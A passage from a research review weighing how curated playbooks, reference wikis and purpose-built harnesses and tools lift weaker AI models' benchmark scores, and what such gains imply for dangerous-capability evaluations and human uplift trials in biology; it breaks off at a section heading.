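The revised *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 model-harness pairs on these tasks. Curated playbooks raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%, nearly the same gain as in the earlier version. With playbooks, scores fell on 13 tasks, but never by more than 7.4 points. The gain in software engineering was now 11.6 points, although the team had also regrouped the tasks into eight fields.

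Fifteen of the models ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so their results are easier to compare. The table sorts them into three groups of five by their scores without playbooks.

| Group | Score without playbooks | Average lift | Average normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | 33.8–51.5% | 12.3 points | 21.6% |
| Middle five | 29.7–33.5% | 18.9 points | 27.8% |
| Weakest five | 16.0–27.5% | 16.0 points | 21.1% |

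The middle group gained most, perhaps because a playbook helps a model that can follow a procedure but doesn't already know it. The groups are small, though, and the models within them differ widely. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest of the fifteen, gained only 4.1 points. GLM 5.1, from the middle group, gained 25.7 points and reached 58.4%. That is higher than GPT-5.5 scored without playbooks (51.5%) but lower than it scored with them (67.3%).

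Other testers have since run the same tasks. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) used 30 of them and found that playbooks helped the stronger model more. GPT-5.5 rose from 31.3% to 67.3%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash from 26.0% to 50.7%. In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) results from November, Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points and reached 65.9%, while the much weaker Qwen 3.8 27B gained 19.0 and reached 38.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score with playbooks, 69.8%, at $0.09 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52.

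A weaker model with good playbooks can therefore overtake a stronger one that has none, but it usually stays behind if both have them.

### How well the playbooks fit the tasks

The 16-point average depends on unusually good material. In one task, the agent has to find the days on which rivers flooded at a set of US monitoring stations. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the task's three playbooks give the address of the flood thresholds, explain how to download the water levels, and include code for counting the days. Together they come close to a full solution, though none contains the answer.

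Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* makes the same criticism, though it praises the benchmark for testing every task with and without playbooks. The reviewers found that contributors had submitted playbooks along with their own tasks. For example, a task about hedge funds came with a script for comparing exactly the two quarters the task covers. The benchmark's rules require contributors to write playbooks independently of the tasks, and Li, Liu and colleagues say contributors followed this rule. A contributor may well have drawn on earlier experience, but few users will find guidance that fits their task so closely. The reviewers therefore think the average gain may be an upper bound.

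The largest gain in the February results, 51.9 points in healthcare, comes from only two tasks. Because a script has to check every answer, the benchmark leaves out work that calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable.

The team chose tasks partly because playbooks help with them, which may also exaggerate the average lift. Contributors had to confirm that their task was "significantly easier with Skills", and according to the revised paper, reviewers rejected tasks on which playbooks made no measurable difference.

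Liu and colleagues tested playbooks that fit the tasks less closely. They collected 34,198 playbooks from public repositories and had agents search this library themselves while working on the SkillsBench tasks. The scores are again percentages of tasks passed.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Curated playbooks supplied | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
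| Search of a library that includes them | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| Search of a library without them | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

When the library had only general playbooks, Opus 4.6's gain fell from 15.8 points to 3.0, and the two weaker models did slightly worse than with no playbook. Differences of a point or two could be chance, but Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring guidance that doesn't apply. Agents often did better when they could rewrite what they had found before starting the task. With the curated playbooks in the library, rewriting raised Opus 4.6's score from 40.1% to 48.2%, though Kimi K2.5's fell from 33.5% to 26.7%.

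Public playbooks for software engineering gave almost no benefit in a separate benchmark. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports that 49 playbooks raised the average pass rate on about 565 tasks by 1.2%. There was no improvement from 39 of them, and three made results worse. Models need little help with software, so public playbooks could help more in other fields.

*SoK* (2026), an early review of research on playbooks, called for other benchmarks to confirm the SkillsBench results. Both Vals AI and Xu and Wu reran SkillsBench's own tasks, so their results confirm the measurement but don't show that it holds for other tasks. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) tested playbooks on a separate set of finance tasks. Curated playbooks raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a 0-to-1 scale, while self-written ones raised it by only 0.005. The gain from curated playbooks was 0.278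 in portfolio construction, where they included tested code, but only 0.054 in analyzing companies' fundamentals.

Much of what a playbook adds may therefore be working software, which is closer to a purpose-built tool than to advice. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also cautions against interpreting these gains as added knowledge. It adds that the gains depend on how well a model does in a given harness without playbooks, so a figure from one harness may not hold in another.

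### Why focused guidance beat full documentation

The most thorough playbooks helped least. In the February results, tasks with comprehensive documentation lost 2.9 points, while tasks with compact or detailed playbooks gained 17 to 19. In the revised benchmark, the longest documentation added 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for compact and standard-length playbooks. Gains were also smaller on tasks with four or more playbooks (10 points) than on tasks with up to three (18 or 19 points).

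Part of the reason may be that both versions of the benchmark limited the agent's working text to about 8,000 tokens and dropped the oldest parts when it ran over. A long manual could therefore push out the agent's own earlier work. With long documentation, the agent must also decide which of many procedures applies.

Li, Liu and colleagues found more specific problems when they read runs that playbooks had made worse. Some playbooks led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or replaced a better approach it would have chosen by itself. Others had it use software it couldn't debug. In each case the playbook described one correct procedure but didn't explain when not to use it.

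The comparison between short and long playbooks is fairly weak evidence, because the playbooks belong to different tasks and only five tasks in the revised benchmark have the longest kind. Xu and Wu kept the tasks the same and rewrote the playbooks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.7 points higher with step-by-step checklists than with general principles, while DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 6.7 points lower. Adding a worked example changed the scores by about one point. But with 30 tasks, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 to 16 points. It also varied how concrete the guidance was while trying to keep the content the same, so it didn't test whether extra content does harm.

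For the chart recorder, a page on tracing drift faults might help a model more than the entire service manual, unless the model needs a voltage that appears only in the manual. Testers who give the model every available document could get a lower score than an attacker who selects documents well.

### Who can write a useful playbook

If only experts could write good playbooks, fewer people could produce them for a dangerous field. The results for playbooks that models wrote themselves seem to support the idea that only experts can write good ones, and these results look even worse in the revised benchmark. Three models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own playbooks than with none, while curated playbooks raised the same models' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

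But the models often failed for reasons that had little to do with expertise. In the revised experiment, one session wrote the playbook and a fresh session attempted the task. Li, Liu and colleagues examined 12 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 10 of them the fresh session never looked at the playbook. In the Claude runs, writing sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. Some playbooks were simply wrong. One insisted that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. (The team later changed the scoring to accept that interpretation.)

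Models do better when they can write guidance from experience. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), a model gradually improves its written guidance as it works. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes this as a cycle of generating attempts, reflecting on them and curating the lessons. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tested playbooks that models had drawn from records of earlier attempts. The playbooks improved performance in 75% of the combinations of field, model that wrote the playbook and model that used it, and worsened it in the other 25%.

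*SkillGen* (2026) gave one model's playbooks to another in 120 comparisons. The playbooks did no harm in 70% of these and added more than five points in 42%. On ALFWorld, a test of simulated household tasks, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the most useful playbooks on average, so the strongest model did not always write the best ones.

A strong model's playbooks can help a weaker model match it. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B scored 98.5% on ALFWorld with playbooks drawn from GPT-4o's attempts, slightly above GPT-4o's own 96.3%. But in *Skill Transfer* (2026), weaker models did worse with playbooks designed around a strong model than with no playbook in six of eight set-ups. On a spreadsheet benchmark, for example, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Adapting the playbooks to the weaker model raised scores by 4.7 to 23.0 points over the originals. One adapted playbook also raised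 the stronger GPT-5.4's score from 67.5% with the original to 81.3%.

*SkillMentor* (2026) suggests this happens because a strong model rarely gets the basic steps wrong, so the playbook it learns to write leaves them out, even though a weaker model still needs them. In these tests, a strong model's playbook was always better than none, but weaker models did better with playbooks based on their own mistakes. Testers measuring what a weak model can do may therefore have to adapt their material to it, which makes the test more expensive and harder to repeat.

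These results reduce the need for expert authors but don't eliminate it. A model can learn from its attempts only if there is some way to tell which ones succeeded. A simulation or a spreadsheet can show this immediately, but in many specialised fields only an expert or a physical experiment can. The finance results also suggest that a model without expert guidance may have little to put in a playbook.

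Experts can share the playbooks they write, but for now the quality of public playbooks is uneven. Li, Liu and colleagues counted about two million of them and gave them an average quality score of 6.2 out of 12, compared with 10.1 for those in SkillsBench. A specialist team could probably match the SkillsBench playbooks, but a novice who depends on public libraries is closer to the agents that searched for general playbooks and gained little or nothing.

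### Reference wikis

A reference wiki organises a subject into linked pages that a model can browse. People can write it, or a model can compile it from source documents in advance. As of December 2026, no published controlled study appears to have compared the scores of weaker and stronger models with and without the same wiki. Existing studies compare wikis with ordinary retrieval.

In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn 24 research papers into a wiki, then answer 13 questions by browsing it. The same model also answered the questions using ordinary retrieval. Two other models graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Cochran preregistered most of the plan.

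With the wiki, the model was much better at connecting findings from different papers than it was with a simple retrieval system. But about 90% of that gap closed when Cochran had the retrieval software break each question into parts and search for each one. The wiki also used about 21 times as many tokens per question. The graders barely agreed on how well the answers stuck to their sources, and 13 questions are too few for firm conclusions.

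Huerta's 2026 study, which Cochran summarises, covered 6,800 questions. A compiled wiki that fitted entirely into the prompt scored 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for retrieval. The wiki fell behind retrieval as the collection grew. The design in *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) compares a wiki with retrieval on the same documents, again using one model for both.

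Comparisons like Cochran's don't show how much a wiki adds to a model's unaided score, and they can't show whether a weaker model would benefit more. It might benefit less, because small models search poorly and so might also browse poorly. But a wiki could also give it connections that a stronger model has already worked out.

Wikis can also help produce playbooks. *WikiSkill* (2026) compiles agents' experience into a wiki and uses it to improve their playbooks. The playbooks often helped models other than the one that had gathered the experience, even models from other families, and stronger source models did not necessarily produce better playbooks. Some playbooks contained workarounds for one model's quirks and made other models perform worse. This is some evidence that a wiki editors have revised for one model may not suit another, but it concerns playbooks derived from a wiki, and the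 wiki itself might transfer better.

### Separating the author from the task

*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford, could answer some of the open questions. It is designed to run every model in four harnesses under three conditions: with no playbook, with one picked for the task, and with a library from which the agent must choose. This should show how much of the improvement depends on the model, on the harness, and on having someone find the right playbook. But the experts who supply the tasks, currently in materials science and biology, also supply the playbooks they use for them, so the playbooks may again fit the tasks more closely than most users could expect.

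Evaluating Evals proposes having one group write the tasks and another write the playbooks, with the playbook writers seeing only a general description of the work. Researchers could try this in a harmless field, with novices, specialists and strong models each writing playbooks for the same hidden tasks. Weak and strong models would then attempt the tasks with each set of playbooks. Li, Liu and colleagues also want controls in which models receive irrelevant text of the same length, or plain documentation found by retrieval, to test whether the procedure itself makes the difference. The experiment could also include a wiki with the same content as the documentation.

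For dangerous capability evaluations, the most important comparison would be between playbooks written by specialists and those written by strong models. If only specialists' playbooks helped weaker models a lot, testers could leave them out when assessing what an unaided novice could do and include them when assessing a skilled team. If strong models' playbooks worked nearly as well, anyone with access to such a model could produce them, so testers would need to include them in both cases.

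## How much purpose-built harnesses and tools help weaker models

A model given a playbook still has to carry out the instructions itself. A purpose-built harness can do part of the work for it, such as sorting questions by type, running calculations in code, and rejecting answers in the wrong format. For the chart recorder, the harness might run the standard checks on the drift automatically and leave the model only to choose between two suspect components.

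Most agent tests already use some harness. People disagree about whether a harness made for one field helps much more than a good generic one, and whether any advantage shrinks as models improve. If specialised harnesses help a lot, and mostly help weaker models, a standard test will be most misleading about those models, which tend to get the least scrutiny.

### Harnesses that strong models built

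Some of the largest gains come from *AI4AI at Test-Time*, an August 2026 study led by Salesforce researchers. They had strong models, called builders, write harnesses for a weaker target model whose weights stayed fixed. Each builder could call the target and had 195 sample questions with answers. It wrote a harness, tested it on the samples, studied the mistakes and revised it, typically running about five tests. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 hidden questions.

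The questions came from four tests of theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people know, believe and want. In a typical story, someone moves an object while another person is out of the room, and the question is where the absent person will look for it.

The study covers 72 runs, 57 of them with GPT-5.4-mini as the target. Called directly with a simple prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 across the four tests. Every harness improved on that, by 0.275 on average, and the best, built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.91. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a harness, so an average harness helped more than switching to the larger model would have.

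The builders got these gains mainly by giving the weaker model less to do. All 57 harnesses enforced the answer format, 54 sorted questions by test, and 31 had code that worked out some answers directly. Harnesses that answered more of the questions with code or fixed rules tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. In one run, code and fixed rules answered every question, so the score of 0.88 measures the program rather than the weaker model.

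One test, BigToM, was especially easy to solve this way. Its answers mostly depend on whether a character saw something change, which a program can often tell from the wording, and GPT-5.5's harnesses got every question right. Rules worked less well on stories about what one person thinks another believes. In one such test, the strongest harnesses scored 99.9% on the simplest questions but only 70% on those with four layers of belief.

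These results don't show what a specialised harness adds to a generic one, because the baseline had no harness. On one test with two possible answers, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41% without a harness, which is worse than guessing. Some of its failures therefore probably came from the prompt or the answer format, and a good generic harness might have fixed those too. The builders also had 195 solved examples from the same tests, and someone working on an unfamiliar problem would rarely have anything similar.

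The researchers also had five of the builders write harnesses for a stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives average accuracy. The middle column shows the results for the same five builders, and the last column shows the results for UserHarness, a harness that people designed for this kind of question.

| Target | No harness | Harnesses from five builders | Human-designed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
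| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.939 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.761 | 0.871 | 0.941 |

The harnesses raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker model, by 26 points and Gemini's by 11. They lowered Gemini's score in nine of 20 combinations of builder and test, mostly where it already did well, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. The study attributes the difference to headroom, the distance between a model's unaided score and a perfect one, which had a correlation of 0.75 with the gain.

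Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a low starting score raises both the gain (the new score minus the old one) and the headroom (1 minus the old score). Normalized gain, the measure used for SkillsBench, is more even across the two models, with GPT-5.4-mini achieving 51% of its possible improvement and Gemini 46%. With the human-designed harness, though, the 27-point gap between their scores almost disappeared.

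### Comparisons with good generic harnesses

In a February 2026 note, METR made a comparison closer to the disputed question. Its time-horizon tests mostly use two general harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Triframe adds an adviser, generates several possible actions at each step, and carries out the one that other copies of the model rate highest. Critics suspected that these harnesses understate what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex.

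METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. To allow for chance, it used bootstrapping, redrawing the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

To check that the comparison was fair, METR rescored answers that its software had wrongly rejected because of stray spaces, looked for cheating, and gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens. The extra tokens barely changed the preliminary result.

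The transcripts suggest why the companies' harnesses did no better. People usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

METR acknowledges that its versions of the two harnesses were somewhat unpolished, and that OpenAI's separate GPT-5-Codex model might work better with Codex. The comparison was also demanding because each company's harness was compared with the stronger of METR's own two harnesses for that model. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did the reverse.

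These results are good evidence that a company's work on its own coding harness doesn't automatically raise scores on autonomous tasks. They are weaker evidence about harnesses made for a particular field. Claude Code and Codex are specialised for programming, but they include no ready-made solutions to METR's tasks, and those tasks already suit a model that can run commands and write code.

Generic harnesses can differ a great deal from one another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three of them on GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. One was ReAct, another had a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before starting work. Five models attempted 139 questions up to three times in each harness.

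The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst harnesses. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault that interfered with the Claude models.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

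Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that harnesses would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 did about equally well in all three harnesses.

Differences in tools may explain as much of the 28-point gap as differences in how each harness organised the work. ReAct had no text editor and used a different web tool from the other two harnesses. In Starace's statistical model, those two had nearly the same advantage over ReAct for Opus, as one would expect if tools mattered most. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to control costs, so a harness that made them plan may have replaced planning they would normally do unprompted. Chance alone would also produce some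 gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the harnesses were identical.

The study didn't test a specialised harness, but it shows how easily a comparison with one could mislead. If a company had tested Opus in ReAct and then scored 84% with its own specialised harness, it might have credited the specialised design with a 28-point gain that another generic harness would also have provided.

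### Cyber tests and the open-model gap

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows the effect of a better harness in cyber, one of the dangerous fields. AISI spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model. The model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points compared with AISI's previous best harness, under the usual token cap. The new harness needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to succeed on 25% of the tasks. AISI concludes that better scaffolding consistently improves its cyber results and that current evaluations may understate what models can do.

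This comparison is more informative than one with a bare model, because AISI already had a working harness. But it covers a single unnamed model, so it doesn't show whether a weaker one would gain more. AISI also calls the test tasks a development set in one place but says elsewhere that it developed the harness on separate tasks. If it tuned the harness on the test tasks, some of the gain might not carry over to new ones.

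For ordinary programming, AISI compared the best models in a simple ReAct harness with the best agents that outside developers had built. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, the outside agents' advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and later appeared to shrink. AISI couldn't tell whether newer models needed less help, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet built good harnesses for the newest models.

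The value of a harness to someone with a weaker model depends partly on how far behind that model is. AISI's December 2025 report put the gap between open and closed models at four months on a general index and eight on METR's time-horizon tests. More recent estimates vary with the field and the method:

- AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity in July 2026. It hadn't tried to optimise the set-up for the open models, and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.
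- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an Epoch AI index of cyber tests, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

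AISI's 10-point harness gain equals roughly five months of progress by the best models, whose success rate on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025, or about two points a month. A good harness could therefore make up for much of an open model's lag behind a closed model in an ordinary harness. This estimate is only an order of magnitude, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and AISI measured the harness gain on a leading model. A closed model with an equally good harness would also pull ahead again.

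### Chemistry tools that helped and tools that didn't

Chemistry is a useful test of purpose-built tools because language models are bad at some routine jobs that ordinary chemistry software does well. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) gave two models 29 tools, including a database search, calculators and programs that predict molecular properties. They tested the models on specialised tasks and exam questions. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

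| Test | GPT-4o, alone → with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a structural code into a chemical name | 0 → 70 | 2 → 70 |
| Predicting drug side effects | 44 → 70 | 62 → 68 |
| School and college questions | 80.5 → 71.0 | 76.7 → 70.0 |
| College calculations | 60.7 → 60.1 | 60.7 → 65.9 |
| Graduate questions | 40.5 → 33.8 | 52.3 → 45.9 |

On the first two tasks, performance depended mostly on the tools, and the models scored almost the same when they had them. At predicting side effects, GPT-4o scored 18 points below Claude without the tools and two points above it with them. When the agent failed on specialised tasks, the cause was nearly always a wrong result from a tool. Each of these tasks had only 50 questions, so small differences between the models mean little.

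The tools made both models worse on most of the exam questions. A chemist who reviewed GPT-4o's failures on the school and college questions attributed more than 90% of them to faulty reasoning, such as misapplying a fact or choosing the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracted the model from the question.

The right tool mattered more than a chemistry harness. ChemCrow, an earlier chemistry agent with 18 tools, got only 2% of the naming questions right with either GPT-4o or Claude. It also lowered their scores on side effects, to 36% for GPT-4o and 32% for Claude, apparently because it had no good tool for predicting side effects.

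These models are from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at ignoring a tool they don't need. More recent studies still disagree about which models benefit most. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks with 75 specialised tools, and found that stronger models gained more from access to them. The best model's overall score was only 0.545 out of 1. Agents often ran the software successfully but submitted a chemically invalid result, for instance after starting a calculation with the wrong settings. The model that ranked twelfth overall was the best at choosing a series of experiments within a budget, so a model's overall rank is a poor guide to how well it does each kind of task.

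Organising the work can also help when the tools stay the same. In *TMCS*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a harness for adjusting molecules to improve properties such as solubility. It supplies worked examples, checks each proposed change with software, and lets the model revise its approach up to three times. Both Llama 3.3 70B and the much stronger GPT-5.4 did better with it. The comparison models could use the same property calculations, so the gain didn't come from those alone, but the harness also made more attempts.

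Training also makes a difference. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared two kinds of model of about the same size, fine-tuned on the same data and given the same tool budget. One kind scored 19.9% higher overall. A model's weak result with good tools may therefore reflect how it learned to use them.

### What could reconcile the results

The studies measure gains from different starting points. The theory-of-mind study started with a simple prompt and no harness. METR and AISI started with harnesses that already worked well; METR found no clear gain, and AISI found a gain of about 10 points. Project Naptime found a much larger gain with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model with a low starting score.

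How much of the work the harness does is probably just as important. Let *d* be the share of tasks that its code or tools can solve, *p* their accuracy on those tasks, and *q* the model's accuracy on the rest. Then

score = *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *q*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weaker model gets 40% of tasks right alone and a stronger one 70%, and that each has the same success rate on the tasks the tools don't handle. If the tools handle 80% of the tasks with 90% accuracy, the weaker model's score rises to 80% and the stronger one's to 86%, so the gap falls from 30 points to six. If the tools handle only 10% of the tasks, the scores are 45% and 72%, and the gap is still 27 points.

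This fits the naming task in chemistry and the theory-of-mind questions, where software could produce most of the answers. It also fits METR's result, since Claude Code and Codex add little to what a model can already do with a command line. But the formula assumes that both models use the tools equally well. That is reasonable when the harness calls the right tool automatically or the choice of tool is obvious. In *Crucible*, models had to choose among many tools, set them up and judge the output, and stronger models benefited more.

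How closely a harness fits the test also matters. A builder with 195 solved examples can write rules for the kinds of questions it has seen, but those rules may be worthless if the questions change. Similarly, SkillsBench's playbooks helped more than general ones from public libraries. A program that converts chemical names and a rule that exploits how BigToM words its questions both raise scores, but only the program clearly adds to effective capability, because it would be useful to any chemist while the rule helps only with BigToM.

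The evidence is mixed on whether harnesses matter less as models improve. Developers can train a model to plan, check its work and recover from errors, so harnesses that mainly help with these tasks should lose their advantage. The SWE-bench trend fits this prediction, but Opus 4.7's GAIA results don't. Tools that give a model access to specialised software or data may remain useful for longer.

The line between generic and purpose-built harnesses is also becoming less clear. In the theory-of-mind study, GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points with harnesses it wrote for itself, compared with 27 to 31 points with harnesses written by other builders in the same coding environments. A model given a generic harness that lets it write and keep its own code may therefore build a purpose-built one during the test, if it has enough time and some way to check its answers.

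### What would settle the matter

Researchers would need to separate the effect of specialised tools from the effect of how a harness organises the work. In a harmless field such as instrument repair, they could run the same models in a well-tuned generic harness, in that harness with specialised tools added, and in a purpose-built harness with the same tools. Every set-up should allow code and web search, leave the models' reasoning on, and have the same token and cost limits. If the models did nearly as well in the second set-up as in the third, testers would need good tools for each field but could use the same harness across fields.

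The people or models that build the harnesses shouldn't see the test questions. Giving some builders solved examples and others only a description of the field would show how much of the gain depends on practice with similar questions. The researchers should also report how many answers the code produced without the model, and test each harness on a second set of tasks from another source.

To find out whether the harness's advantage shrinks as models improve, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several generations of open and closed models. Keeping the original harness would show whether newer models still need it. Researchers should also let builders make a new harness for each generation, because one tuned to an old model's mistakes may hold back a better model that no longer makes them.

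## Whether higher test scores mean more danger

If a folder of well-chosen documents raises a model's score on a biology test from 50% to 70%, the model may still be no more dangerous. The main obstacle to causing harm may be something the documents can't supply, such as practical skill, materials or money. Or the documents may help people just as much without a model, in which case the danger comes from the documents.

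Good documents can still matter when the practical work is the main obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of people can plan a difficult experiment correctly and 5% of those can carry it out, so 2% succeed. If a model with good documents raises the share with a correct plan to 80%, 4% succeed. The 40-point gain in planning adds only two points to the success rate, but twice as many people succeed. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people who need help with the plan are likely to be worse at the practical work too.

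### Measuring people instead of models

A test of the model alone can't show how much of a gain reaches the laboratory. Human uplift studies come closer. In the simplest design, researchers randomly give some people a model and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio as the main measure:

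*U* = people's performance with the model / people's performance without it

*U* is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, so a value of 1 means the model made no difference. If people can do the task only with the model, *U* is infinite, which is treated as a warning that the model has given someone an ability they lacked. The ratio doesn't show the starting rate, so a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give *U* = 5.

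Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations of this kind on harmful tasks. Four gave no figures, and the ratios in the other five ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Some groups had as few as eight people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

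### Results on paper

AISI reported in December 2025 that non-experts who used frontier models to write step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering viruses had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet.

The 4.7 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. The odds ratio always exceeds the ratio of success rates when the model helps, so 4.7 should not be read as "almost five times as likely".

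*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), reports a similar result for a wider range of work on a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four sets that had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

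The best model working alone often outscored novices who used models. On one set of questions, it scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422, though novices with models beat the best model alone on a set of very difficult exam questions. The novices therefore often got less out of the models than the models could deliver, and the same could happen with domain material. A curated corpus might raise a model's own score by 20 points but help a novice much less, because the novice asks the wrong question or doesn't trust the right answer.

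A good written protocol also doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. AISI scores model-written protocols for feasibility, and checked its scoring by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory. A feasible protocol should work for somebody who can follow it, but AISI notes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow as well as to write. In the chart recorder example, a model could give the technician a perfect procedure for replacing the faulty component, and the technician could still ruin the circuit board with the soldering iron.

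AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This gives some support to the view that a model's performance on written tests carries over to laboratory work, but more motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

### The Active Site trial

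The largest public test of hands-on work found much less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no technical instruction.

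All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76. Three of the five tasks stood in for the core steps of making a virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

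Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The lower rate doesn't show that the models hindered people. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

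More detailed comparisons slightly favoured the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant, including the largest (68.8% against 55.3%). That group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

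The trial was planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates observed, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

Participants didn't always get the best from the models. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, and heavier use didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

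Nobody in the trial had a curated corpus, a playbook or a purpose-built harness, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the effect of extra scaffolding and tools. One of the trial's organisers writes in an account published by METR (2026) that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial of a new model could therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with it. On the other hand, success would have been less likely if participants had also had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the separate tasks into one continuous piece of work.

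### What the reanalysis changed

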